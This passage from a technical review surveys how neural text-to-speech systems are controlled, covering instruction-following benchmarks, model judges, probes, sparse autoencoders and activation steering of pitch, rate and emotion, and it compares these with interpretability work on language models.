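Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do You Hear What I Mean?* with five systems and more than 60,000 human ratings. They asked the systems for different degrees of loudness, pitch, speed and emotion, and for emotions of increasing strength, from "satisfied" to "ecstatic". Only OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts reliably produced the degrees in the right order. Two versions of Parler-TTS changed little from one degree to the next, PromptTTS++ barely changed its loudness, and UniAudio sometimes sounded more intense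 when given a milder word than when given a stronger one.

Emphasis was harder to control. Lin and colleagues named a word for the system to stress, then asked listeners which word stood out. The best system, again gpt-4o-mini-tts, succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time, while guessing would succeed about 14 per cent of the time. A user of Merlin could have stressed the word by raising its F0 and lengthening it.

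The listeners themselves identified the emphasised word only 41 per cent of the time on check recordings with known answers. Even a perfect system might therefore have scored well below 100 per cent, so 26.5 per cent is less bad than it looks. The result still shows weak control, but the listeners' errors make it impossible to say how weak.

Requests for a child, teenager, adult or elderly person produced the right age at most 29.4 per cent of the time. Each age was requested equally often, so a system that always produced a convincing adult would have scored 25 per cent. gpt-4o-mini-tts came close to doing this. When it attempted an elderly voice, 163 of the listeners' 180 judgements were "adult". Listeners passed 59 per cent of the age checks, so their mistakes explain only part of this result. The product's design probably matters more. Huang and colleagues point out that gpt-4o-mini-tts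 makes users choose from a fixed list of voices, and that instructions can't change the chosen voice much.

### Testing complex requests

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MINT-Bench*, tested a wider range of requests in ten languages, with about 1,000 each in English and Chinese and 300 in each of the others. A Gemini model listened to every result and gave it 1, 2 or 3 points for poor, partial or strong compliance. The system's instruction score is

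*p* · (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the score for one result, *N* is the number of results, and *p* is the share of checked results in which a speech recogniser found few enough wrong words. A system that follows the style but garbles the text therefore loses points.

In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 2.44, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 2.39 and ElevenLabs with 2.23. For individual types of request, Chen, Hu and colleagues report a second score that adds up to two points for natural and expressive speech, for a maximum of 5. These are some of the English results:

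| System | One attribute | Changing mid-sentence | Conflicting attributes | Disfluent speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.81 | 3.54 | 3.25 | 2.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.64 | 3.80 | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| ElevenLabs | 3.06 | 2.50 | 3.30 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 2.96 | 1.99 | 2.79 | 1.20 |
| gpt-4o-mini-tts | 2.42 | 2.24 | 2.40 | 1.30 |
| Parler-TTS Large | 1.85 | 0.88 | 1.39 | 1.15 |

Most systems did worse when a quality had to change during the sentence, such as from slow, quiet and thoughtful to fast, loud and angry. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled changes better than single attributes, and ElevenLabs did better with conflicting attributes. Nearly every system did worst on disfluent speech. Their training mostly rewards fluent reading, which may explain this weakness.

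Gemini systems came first in a test that one Gemini model judged and another had helped write. To check the judge, Chen, Hu and colleagues had people rate some of the speech. The judge's scores correlated with people's average ratings at 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the language, while individual people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.69 to 0.79. This comparison gives the judge an advantage, because an average of many people's ratings is easier to match than one person's. The published correlations also don't rule out favouritism, because they combine Gemini's speech with that of three other systems.

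InstructTTSEval gives another reason for caution. Its 2,000 clips come mostly from films and television. Gemini described 12 features of each clip, such as pitch, accent and emotion, and GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions as looser style directions and as roles to play. Gemini then judged whether each system's speech matched the instructions. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 88.7 per cent of the time, while the original clips passed only 84.3 per cent. The synthesiser is unlikely to have performed the scenes better than the actors. Part of the gap arises because some instructions matched the clips less closely after rewriting, but Huang and colleagues also suspect that language models favour their own output. Gemini's judgements agreed with people's on 79 per cent of clips overall and 71 per cent for role-play, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

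The judge changes too. Its original version is no longer available, according to *FireRedAudio* (2026), whose developers therefore rescored every system with a later version. The same original English clips that passed 96.2 per cent of the time on the detailed instructions in 2025 pass 92.5 per cent of the time in *TTSonic*.

### Why gpt-4o-mini-tts came first and then ninth

The system that did best in Lin and colleagues' study came only ninth of 13 on MINT-Bench in English, with an instruction score of 1.69, mainly because it faced stronger competition there. Lin and colleagues compared it with PromptTTS++, UniAudio and two versions of Parler-TTS, but not with Gemini or ElevenLabs. On MINT-Bench it still beat both versions of Parler-TTS, the only other systems in both studies.

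The tests also measured different abilities. Lin and colleagues tested whether "very" produced more of a quality than "slightly", while MINT-Bench includes many requests for a particular kind of speaker, which a system with fixed voices can't easily satisfy. A system could order the degrees of a quality correctly and still be unable to produce a child's voice.

Neither ranking is likely to last. On the detailed Chinese instructions in InstructTTSEval, the open system VoxInstruct scored 47.5 per cent in June 2025. TTSonic scored 88.8 per cent in November 2026, close to the 91.0 per cent for the original clips. Its English score was 77.6 per cent, behind the best rivals. The change of judge makes these comparisons rough, but it can't explain a gain of 41 points. Human ratings also provide some evidence of progress. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), listeners gave the new system a win rate of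 44.8 per cent for following instructions, compared with 30.9 per cent for its predecessor.

### Characters, scenes and moods

Written descriptions work best for qualities that combine many settings. DECtalk had numeric settings for breathiness and pitch range, but a user who wanted it to sound like a teacher scolding a student had to work out which ones to change, and when. A user who describes the voice can leave that to the network.

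On MINT-Bench, ElevenLabs scored 3.95 for scenes and 3.66 for characters, well above its 3.06 for a single attribute. A character description gives a system several hints about the voice and leaves room for many acceptable readings. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* page advertises voices designed from descriptions, such as an "eccentric fantasy character". Descriptions are also quick to change. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) edited a few words of a character prompt for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS to ask for a Newcastle accent and then an Exeter one, whereas a DECtalk engineer would have had to write new pronunciation rules for each.

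The results are uneven. Huang and colleagues listened to difficult cases and found that Gemini and gpt-4o-mini-tts could produce a laugh on request, but no system produced a sigh or a scream. Scene descriptions can also be too vague. Shen et al. (2026) found in *Harness TTS* that two open systems followed instructions better when another layer of software planned the delivery first, and that this helped more with scenes than with simple parameters.

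### What else changes when the voice gets deeper?

Benchmarks of this kind reward a system for following the instruction, but don't penalise it for changing something else too. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Adherence*, tested directly whether systems could change one quality of a voice without changing others. They had three open systems read ten texts in six people's voices, first normally and then with an instruction such as "deep" or "bright", and measured the difference. They did this three times with different random seeds to see how much the speech varied when the instruction stayed the same.

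"Deep" usually moved the voice in the right direction, but the change clearly exceeded the random variation in only 58 of 540 attempts. When a system did respond clearly to a word, the speech also changed substantially in some other way, such as speed or loudness, in 55 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the system and the word. Overall, 4.8 per cent of single attempts made the requested change, kept the words and speaker intact, and left the other measurements roughly unchanged. Making three attempts and choosing the best raised this to about 14 per cent.

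These figures probably overstate the side effects. For "deep", Zhou and Wu counted a fall in the average frequency of the sound as a side effect, though many listeners would consider it part of a deep voice. But in a small listening test, people heard an unrequested change in 51 per cent of pairs, exactly as often as they heard the requested one.

A plain request for lower pitch reduced F0 by only 5 to 7 Hz on average. The instruction didn't specify an amount, so this isn't an error, but a user who wants a 20 Hz drop can only try stronger words. Even a nonsense word shifted several measurements in some systems.

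### Descriptions that depend on measurements

*InstCharVoice* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable descriptions of speech are when a model writes them from audio alone. To produce descriptions for training a synthesiser, the researchers had Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts audio, describe recordings of Chinese speech. Ten native speakers judged only 35.75 per cent of the descriptions consistent with the recording. The researchers then had to go back to the kind of numbers that descriptions were supposed to replace. They gave the model measurements of each character's duration, pitch, energy, tone and following pause, and had it revise its descriptions, which raised the share to 84.50 per cent.

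Their synthesiser, InstCharVoice, also uses those quantities when it speaks. It predicts all five for each character before generating the sound, and a user can supply them as numbers instead. Nie and colleagues could therefore measure how closely the same system reproduced a real recording from words and from numbers. The table gives the average errors on a normalised scale:

| Quantity | Three rival systems, words | InstCharVoice, no instruction | InstCharVoice, words | InstCharVoice, numbers |
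|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.106–0.116 | 0.097 | 0.077 | 0.039 |
| Energy | 0.141–0.193 | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.054 |
| Pitch | 0.229–0.238 | 0.240 | 0.186 | 0.107 |

Even with instructions about particular characters, the rival systems, including Qwen3-TTS and CosyVoice3, came no closer to the recording than InstCharVoice did without any, apart from small differences in pitch and energy. Instructions in words brought InstCharVoice closer, and numbers roughly halved the remaining error. The comparison is approximate because the last column covers every character, while the others cover only those the instruction mentioned. Some of the gap would remain even with a perfect synthesiser, because "stress this word" fits many pitches and the recording has only one of them.

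InstCharVoice's training also lets a user set the pitch of one character and leave everything else to the instruction. Nie and colleagues haven't yet tested how well that works.

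## Can controls be found inside a network that is already trained?

Engineers have to plan extra inputs, separate codes and written instructions before they train a synthesiser. Some researchers instead search a trained synthesiser for internal values that already act like settings, then change those values while it generates speech. This doesn't require retraining, and a few hundred recordings can be enough to find a control.

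Most of this work is on transformers, the kind of network that predicts speech tokens in CosyVoice3 and Qwen3-TTS. A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and each layer calculates something from the list and adds the result back in. In CosyVoice3 the list has 896 numbers, and each speech token covers 40 milliseconds. A "k" that lasts 80 milliseconds therefore spans two tokens and has two lists.

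A property such as pitch or voicing may correspond to a *direction* rather than a single number. A direction is a fixed mixture of all 896 numbers, like the rotated sliders that mixed pitch with F2. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, found such directions in networks that had learned from unlabelled speech, using data from 96 languages. The sounds "d" and "t" differ mainly in voicing. Subtracting the network's representation of "t" from that of "d" and adding the difference to "p" gave "b". Adding more or less of the difference gave a continuum of voicing, much like the one from "pa" to "ba" that phoneticians made with Klatt's synthesiser.

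### Reading a property with a probe

The probes that researchers use to check codes for leaked speaker information also work on the residual stream. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results, so that a high total means, for example, laughter. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) trained probes on CosyVoice3 to tell 500 laughs from 500 clips of neutral speech. They scored each probe by its AUC, which is how often it gives a random laugh a higher total than a random neutral clip. The probes scored 0.885 at the start of the network and 1.000 from layer 8 onwards, where guessing would score 0.5. Probes for emotion and accent did about as well.

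These scores may be too high. The laughs came from one collection of recordings and the neutral speech from another, so a probe could have partly learned to recognise the microphone or the room. Even an accurate score wouldn't show that the network uses the information to choose the next sound.

### Splitting the stream into features

A probe can find only what someone has decided to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, produces its own list of candidates. The autoencoders used for disentanglement squeeze speech into a short code, whereas an SAE expands it. Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs turn the 896 numbers into 16,384 features but let only about 50 be active for any token. They then rebuild the original list from the active ones:

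*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *h* is the list, *b* is a constant, *z*₁ is the strength of the first feature and *d*₁ is its direction. Because only a few features can be active at once, training favours ones that describe something that recurs. During a "k", for example, the features for that consonant and for the speaker's gender and speed might be active, while the laughter feature stays at zero.

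The researchers trained SAEs at several layers and looked most closely at layer 20. One feature there responded to the sound "k", and another to the word "British" in descriptions of a speaker's accent. A third responded to stuttering in both the text and the speech.

Koriagin and colleagues gave Gemini the five examples that activated each feature most strongly, as text, one-second clips or both, and had it describe in a sentence what they had in common. Gemini then rated how well other examples fitted that label. The AUC was 0.921 for features that responded mainly to text, 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for mixed ones, which is barely better than guessing. A low score could come from a bad label rather than the feature itself, because a feature may respond to only 40 milliseconds of a one-second clip. The scores could also be too high because, as the researchers point out, Gemini both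 wrote and tested the labels and so could repeat its own mistakes.

Measurements should capture acoustic properties more reliably than written descriptions do. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) fitted linear formulas that relate sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to pitch, amplitude and timbre.

### Turning up one feature

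*Activation steering* changes the residual stream while the network runs. Koriagin and colleagues did this through the SAE. At each speech token, their program converted the list into features, raised or lowered one of them, and put the rebuilt list back in the network. They tried three features with 40 voices and ten texts, and used separate software to measure the results:

| Feature | What they measured | Lowered | Unchanged | Raised |
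|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Probability of laughter | not reported | 0.015 | 0.791 |
| Gender | Probability that the voice is male | 0.944 | 0.629 | 0.063 |
| Speaking rate | Voiced duration | 10.57 s | 3.96 s | 2.75 s |

These effects are large, and they don't depend on Gemini's labels being right. They show that the features influence the speech, which a probe can't show. However, *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) notes that these were three selected features. Koriagin and colleagues report that changing the speed preserved the wording, but they give no figures for its effect on pitch.

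### Adding a push or clamping to a target

In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026), Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues controlled speed without an SAE. They needed recordings that differed in speed and as little else as possible, so they made a slower and a faster copy of each of 500 utterances with WSOLA, a 1993 algorithm that stretches or compresses a recording without changing its pitch.

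They ran all three versions through a synthesiser and averaged the residual stream at one layer for each speed. The direction *v* points from the slow average to the fast one and has length 1. The position of any list *h* along that direction is

*s*(*h*) = (*h* − *c*) · *v*

where *c* is the average for normal speed, so *s* is around zero for ordinary speech. The unit of control, Δ, is half the distance between the slow and fast groups. In Qwen3-TTS it was 1.85. When the researchers used naturally slow and fast speech instead, Δ was only 0.31, because the slow and fast recordings also contained different words.

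The user chooses a strength *k*, which is negative for slower speech. The usual way to steer is to add the same push at every token:

*h* ← *h* + *k*Δ*v*

Verdini and colleagues compared this with *clamping*, which moves the list to a fixed position along the direction:

*h* ← *h* + (*k*Δ − *s*(*h*))*v*

Suppose *k* is −2, so *k*Δ is −3.7. At the first token *s* might be 0, and adding and clamping both move it to −3.7. A few tokens later the speech is already slow, and *s* might be −3.0 before the program intervenes. Adding then moves it to −6.7, while clamping moves it only to −3.7. If *s* has overshot to −5.0, adding moves it to −8.7, while clamping brings it back to −3.7. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the effects of excessive pushes build up.

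The researchers tested both rules at *k* = −2 with one 17-word sentence, in 50 voices for Qwen3-TTS and 20 for each of the other two systems:

| System and rule | Words per second | Word error rate | Similarity to the cloned voice | Outputs that never ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, unsteered | 3.54 | 6.6% | 0.71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-TTS, adding | 0.56 | 86.1% | 0.10 | 92% |
| Qwen3-TTS, clamping | 2.14 | 8.6% | 0.52 | 0% |
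| MOSS-TTS, unsteered | 3.48 | 13.5% | 0.84 | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS, adding | 0.67 | 40.6% | 0.53 | 25% |
| MOSS-TTS, clamping | 2.05 | 9.1% | 0.79 | 0% |
| CosyVoice2, unsteered | 3.44 | 7.3% | 0.81 | 0% |
| CosyVoice2, adding | 2.13 | 55.3% | 0.73 | 0% |
| CosyVoice2, clamping | 2.46 | 16.2% | 0.81 | 0% |

Clamping kept the speech from Qwen3-TTS intelligible but made the voice noticeably less like that of the person being copied. The other two systems preserved the voice much better.

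Many steering methods also rescale the edited list to its original magnitude. Yang and Hansen (2026) do this when they subtract an accent in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*. Rescaling didn't prevent the failures caused by adding.

At milder settings, the better rule depended on the system. When Verdini and colleagues tried to make CosyVoice2 speak 25 per cent faster, clamping gave a word error rate of 17.6 per cent. Adding gave 4.1 per cent, but made the speech only 16 per cent faster.

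### Why reading a property isn't enough to change it

A probe could tell slow speech from fast at almost every layer of all three systems. Verdini and colleagues then clamped one layer at a time and measured how far the speaking rate moved. It hardly moved when they clamped early layers, moved most about halfway through the network, and moved less towards the output. The researchers don't establish why. Later layers may not rely on the early copy of the information, and a change near the output leaves few layers to respond to it. Someone looking for a control has to try changing each layer, because the probe's score doesn't show which will work.

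The direction in which the network is pushed matters as well as the layer. Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, studied the melody that distinguishes "It's Marilyn." from "It's Marilyn?" in two systems, CSM and Fish Audio S2. A probe separated the two melodies, but pushing the network along the probe's direction moved the pitch only 5 per cent of the way from one melody to the other in CSM and 14 per cent in S2. Pushing along the difference between the network's average activations for the two melodies moved it about three quarters of the way in both systems. A probe can separate the melodies using any reliable difference between them, even one that has little influence on the sound.

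Vigneaux and Cole also located the melody by swapping parts of the calculation between a statement and a matching question. In both systems, a large network chooses the first codec token for each moment, and a smaller one fills in the rest. When the smaller network received the large network's internal state from the question, the statement took on the question's rising pitch. Swapping only the first token did not affect the melody in CSM and had a small effect in S2. A user who wants to change the intonation therefore has to change the large network's internal state.

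Koriagin and colleagues' results show the opposite mismatch. At layer 20, the feature that mattered most to the laughter probe scored only 0.695 by itself, yet raising a single laughter feature at that layer usually made the voice laugh. These may have been different features, but a property can evidently be hard to detect from one feature and still easy to change with one.

### Steering emotion

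*EmoSteer-TTS* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) steered emotion in a different part of the synthesiser, the flow-matching module, which builds a mel-spectrogram in small steps. The researchers used 6,900 clips to find the average difference between neutral and emotional speech, and added it during synthesis. With F5-TTS, similarity to real emotional recordings rose from 0.055 to 0.275, while the word error rate rose only from 2.14 to 2.79 per cent.

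Listeners gave the steered system 4.00 out of 5 for matching the intended strength of emotion, and the best rival 3.50. The rivals' scores came from their own demonstration clips, so the comparison is only rough. The main tests used a steering strength of 2, and at 3 the speech could become unintelligible.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, broke emotion into smaller pieces. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the language model in IndexTTS2. To find features for anger, they generated the same sentences in the same voices with angry and neutral delivery, and looked for features that were active only in the angry versions. They raised six features for each emotion and compared the result with two alternatives, one that added the average difference between emotional and neutral speech and one that raised six random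 features. Twenty people rated the speech from 0 to 5:

| Method | Right emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Six chosen features | 3.22 | 3.49 |
| Average difference | 3.10 | 3.38 |
| Six random features | 1.82 | 3.22 |

The chosen features did only slightly better than the average difference, which is much simpler to calculate. Their main advantage is that a person can examine them separately. One raised the average F0 from 168 to 191 Hz without significantly changing the duration. An automatic measure of emotion would have been a poor guide, because for anger it gave the chosen features 0.912 and the random ones 0.892, although listeners could easily tell the two versions apart.

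Researchers disagree about which part of a synthesiser to steer. In *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026) tested both the language model and the flow-matching module of CosyVoice2. With familiar speakers, probes identified emotion with 89 per cent accuracy in the flow-matching module and 80 per cent in the language model. With new speakers, accuracy fell to 62 per cent in the flow-matching module and 71 per cent in the language model. The flow-matching probes had probably learned something about the familiar voices as well as the emotion. Steering the language model also gave better control over mixtures of emotions and left the voice's similarity to the speaker at 0.87, while strong steering of the flow-matching module reduced it to 0.81.

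Two other papers also suggest that the language model is the better place to control emotion. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEmo*, gave an emotional sample recording to one part of CosyVoice2 at a time. The recording changed pitch and energy much more when the language model received it. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that changes to individual units in later synthesis modules had almost no effect. These findings are consistent with the success of EmoSteer-TTS with F5-TTS, which has no separate language model to determine the emotion first.

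*CoCoEmo* also chose its layers by probe accuracy, the method that failed for speaking rate. Emotion probes were clearly most accurate in the middle layers of CosyVoice2, which gave at least some basis for choosing between layers, whereas the rate probes were equally accurate at almost every layer.

### How does steering do on the four tests?

Verdini and colleagues provide the best evidence on accuracy. They set the strengths once and tested them on 1,088 new sentences. Speech meant to be 25 per cent faster came out 21 to 33 per cent faster on average, depending on the system and the rule, and speech meant to be 25 per cent slower came out 23 to 32 per cent slower. They didn't test how much individual sentences varied around these averages.

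WSOLA can reach the requested speed exactly by stretching the finished audio. In 800 comparisons, listeners preferred the steered speech 48 per cent of the time and the stretched speech 41 per cent, so steering seems to sound slightly better. Steering also works while the speech is being generated, which suits live use.

Steering was less accurate for intonation. Vigneaux and Cole derived their steering direction from recordings of people imitating different melodies. Depending on the system and direction, 56 to 72 per cent of steered recordings crossed the boundary between rising and falling. But most steered rises ended on a high, level pitch, and only 11 per cent in CSM and 1 per cent in S2 had the melody most typical of a human question. Steering still had more effect than instructions, since 18 style tags such as "questioning" had no clear effect on S2's pitch.

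These controls are only partly independent of one another. Du and colleagues' pitch feature also raised the energy by 16 per cent, and in Vigneaux and Cole's tests, pushing a question towards a falling pitch made the voice hoarser. The side effects were worse in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which steered gender, age and accent in five codecs. Word errors generally rose and estimated quality fell, which suggests that the altered features also carried other information.

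The same experiments show that steering has a limited range. Stronger steering sometimes had less effect, and it raised the predicted age of young voices to 52 at most, while real older speakers averaged 63. Koriagin and colleagues' rate feature could make speech take 2.7 times as long but speed it up by a factor of only 1.4. Many of the blind listeners Proulx describes use much faster speech than that.

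Steering can be combined with fixed random choices, though it doesn't itself remove the random sampling that makes these systems' output hard to repeat. Vigneaux and Cole replayed each recording with the same tokens up to the last word and steered only from there. With the steering strength set to zero, CSM reproduced the original exactly. A phonetician could therefore change the final word and keep everything before it identical.

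### How much of the network do the features explain?

Koriagin and colleagues found that their SAEs could rebuild 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the residual stream in the early layers, but only 82 per cent at layer 20, where they did their steering. The loss was greater for speech tokens than for text. Because their program replaces the original activations with the rebuilt ones, some information disappears even before anyone changes a feature.

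The 82 per cent measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the stream, not how much of the network people understand. An SAE can rebuild the stream accurately from features that nobody can name. Koriagin and colleagues scored labels for about 2,000 of the 16,384 features at layer 20 and published steering results for three. Du and colleagues used 18 of their 4,096 features, six for each of three emotions. Their larger SAE, with 10,240 features, rebuilt the stream more accurately but split emotion among more features, which made emotion harder to interpret.

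The features an SAE finds also depend partly on chance. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (*AudioSAE*, 2026) trained SAEs on Whisper, a speech recogniser, and on HuBERT. Just over half the features reappeared when training started from different random numbers. Erasing one concept also required removing 19 to 27 per cent of the features, so a single clearly labelled feature may be only a small part of how the network represents that concept.

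Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs also cover only part of the synthesiser. They analyse CosyVoice3's language model, but not the flow-matching network or the vocoder, which turn its tokens into sound. Even within the language model, finding a feature that makes the voice laugh doesn't explain how the later layers turn that feature into tokens for laughter.

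## What can interpretability elsewhere learn from speech?

Researchers who study language models face the same gap between changing a network's behaviour and explaining it. Speech is a useful case because engineers started with a synthesiser that people could read at every step, replaced it piece by piece and measured many of the results. Researchers can use that history to test several common beliefs about opaque networks.

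### Was opacity the price of better speech?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model doesn't have to become harder to understand as it becomes more accurate, though many people assume it does. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and which informs American bail and parole decisions. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules found three rules that together do about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

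COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, since experts designed it by hand and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York City is more relevant. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms the team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Interpretable results helped much more, because the team could use them to find and correct mistakes in the data.

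Rudin makes the claim mainly for data with features that mean something to people, such as ages and numbers of offences, and accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is harder to define. Merlin, which worked with F0 and durations, was therefore closer to Rudin's conditions than WaveNet, which worked with waveform samples that mean nothing to people individually.

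Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that building human knowledge into an AI system helps at first, but that progress then levels off and general methods that use more computation do better. One of his examples is a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Entrants that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical systems based on hidden Markov models.

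Speech synthesis followed roughly the same course, as engineers came to rely more on data and less on phonetics. Watts and colleagues also found that the text features a network learned worked better than those experts had designed. But WaveNet achieved most of the measured gain in naturalness while still taking F0 and durations as inputs, and listeners recognised Merlin's words about as quickly as natural ones. Engineers later removed nearly all of Tacotron 2's babbling by adding explicit durations, so in that case putting human knowledge back into a large learned system improved it.

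Sutton's argument is about the long run, so a few years in which explicit durations helped don't refute it. Token systems such as Qwen3-TTS now do without explicit durations and formants, and listeners sometimes mistake their speech for a real person's. The argument is weaker for synthesis because Sutton judges methods by performance and doesn't consider the loss of controls. Speech recognition has a right answer, and nobody who uses a recogniser wants to set the second formant, so engineers could discard models of the vocal tract without taking anything away from users. In synthesis, the quantities that contained the phonetic knowledge were also the controls, so users lost those controls when engineers discarded them.

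Pitch and duration settings seem to have reduced quality little, if at all. The effect of formant settings on quality is still unknown, because ARIS and HiFi-Glot start from recordings and their designers haven't compared them with the best text-to-speech systems. The clearer drawback of interpretable models is the work needed to build them. Rudin concedes that they can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge, and Tacotron's designers gave the expert labour that older systems required as a reason to abandon them.

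### Can settings return without understanding?

None of the speech papers states this conclusion in general terms, but FastSpeech 2 illustrates it. A user can raise the pitch of one phoneme, but nobody can explain how the network's layers turn that change into a spectrogram. HiFi-Glot restores more interpretability because a phonetician can read the resonances of its filter, though a learned network still sets them.

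Image researchers have built something similar. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues describe networks that have to make their predictions through concepts that people have named. One of their systems grades arthritis from X-rays of the knee:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Here *x* is the X-ray, *g* is a network that estimates clinical findings such as bone spurs, and *f* is a second network that calculates the grade *ŷ* from those findings alone. A doctor who sees that *g* has wrongly detected a bone spur can correct the value and get a new grade. These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and these corrections made them more accurate.

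Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that concept values also carried information their names didn't suggest, and that the obvious remedies did not fully remove it. This can happen because *g* usually passes on a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose it gives two knees bone-spur scores of 0.91 and 0.94. Both mean that a spur is probably present, but if *g* and *f* were trained together, *f* could have learned that the higher score also indicates a narrowed joint. A doctor who changed both scores to 1 would then unknowingly erase the information about the joint.

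Speech researchers had the same problem when SpeechSplit's rhythm code was too wide. The F2 setting in ARIS also lost most of its accuracy when training left out formant measurements, though it was still labeled F2.

An explanation can also match a system's behaviour but be wrong about how the system works. Rudin discusses an analysis in which the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a formula that included race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so such a formula could predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS didn't use race.

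A setting that passes its tests provides all the understanding most people need, as long as they stay within the tested range. A game developer who wants a higher voice within that range has no reason to care what happens in the fourth layer. But when Proulx raised Supertonic's speed for his screen reader, it began skipping words, and he could not have predicted this from knowing that the setting worked at lower speeds.

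### Does reading a property show where to change it?

Verdini and colleagues could read speaking rate at almost every layer of their synthesisers, but changing the early layers hardly affected the rate. Researchers trying to edit facts in language models had already met a similar problem.

Researchers often use a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They add noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" until the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restore the original internal values one place at a time. The places that bring the answer back are supposed to hold the fact. Researchers then edit one of these places, and if the answer changes, they take this as confirmation.

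Hase and colleagues (2023) object in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit doesn't show that the edit had to be in that place, that the place was the best one, or that edits work better where the tracing signal is stronger. When they compared tracing with editing, they found that the tracing results gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit, and that they could change facts in layers that tracing had not picked out.

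*AxBench* found a gap between detecting and steering on a larger scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested many methods on two versions of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. They used 500 concepts for each of four places in the networks. In one test, a method had to detect whether a text contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the other, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), following the request (*r*) and being fluent (*f*), and combined them:

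score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. A method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question.

Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by further training. Methods such as the difference between average activations, which Verdini and colleagues used for speaking rate, detected concepts best but mostly steered less well than prompting or further training. SAEs weren't competitive at detecting or steering.

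SAEs have since become somewhat better at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the poor results came partly from badly labelled features. Earlier labels came from a language model that described what activated each feature. They instead took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active in posts with a particular tag and rarely in others. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA, a form of further training that updates only a small number of parameters, but not as well as prompting.

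Simple tags are easier to work into an answer than the original labels, and prompting improved with them too. But easier labels alone don't explain why the features nearly caught up with prompting at including the concept. The features steered almost as well when Jørgensen and Hansen selected them only for how well they matched a tag, without first checking their effect on the output. This is the most awkward result for anyone who separates reading a model from changing it, because it means a good reading can help show where to intervene. The researchers still describe steering with features as "controlled damage", more useful for research than for products.

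Researchers can learn more about a unit by looking at what it does to the output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds "John" when the text concerns either the author of the fourth Gospel or John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether adjusting it will steer the model's output, which would save researchers from testing every candidate.

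Prompting did much worse in speech than in text. Vigneaux and Cole's style tags had no clear effect on pitch in a system where steering moved it most of the way from that of a statement to that of a question. This may be because Gemma was trained to follow written instructions and the concepts in *AxBench* can appear in its answers as words. Synthesisers learn from descriptions such as "a high voice", which don't give the pitch in hertz. The ranking of methods in text may therefore not apply to models that produce something other than text.

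### What could play the part of acoustics?

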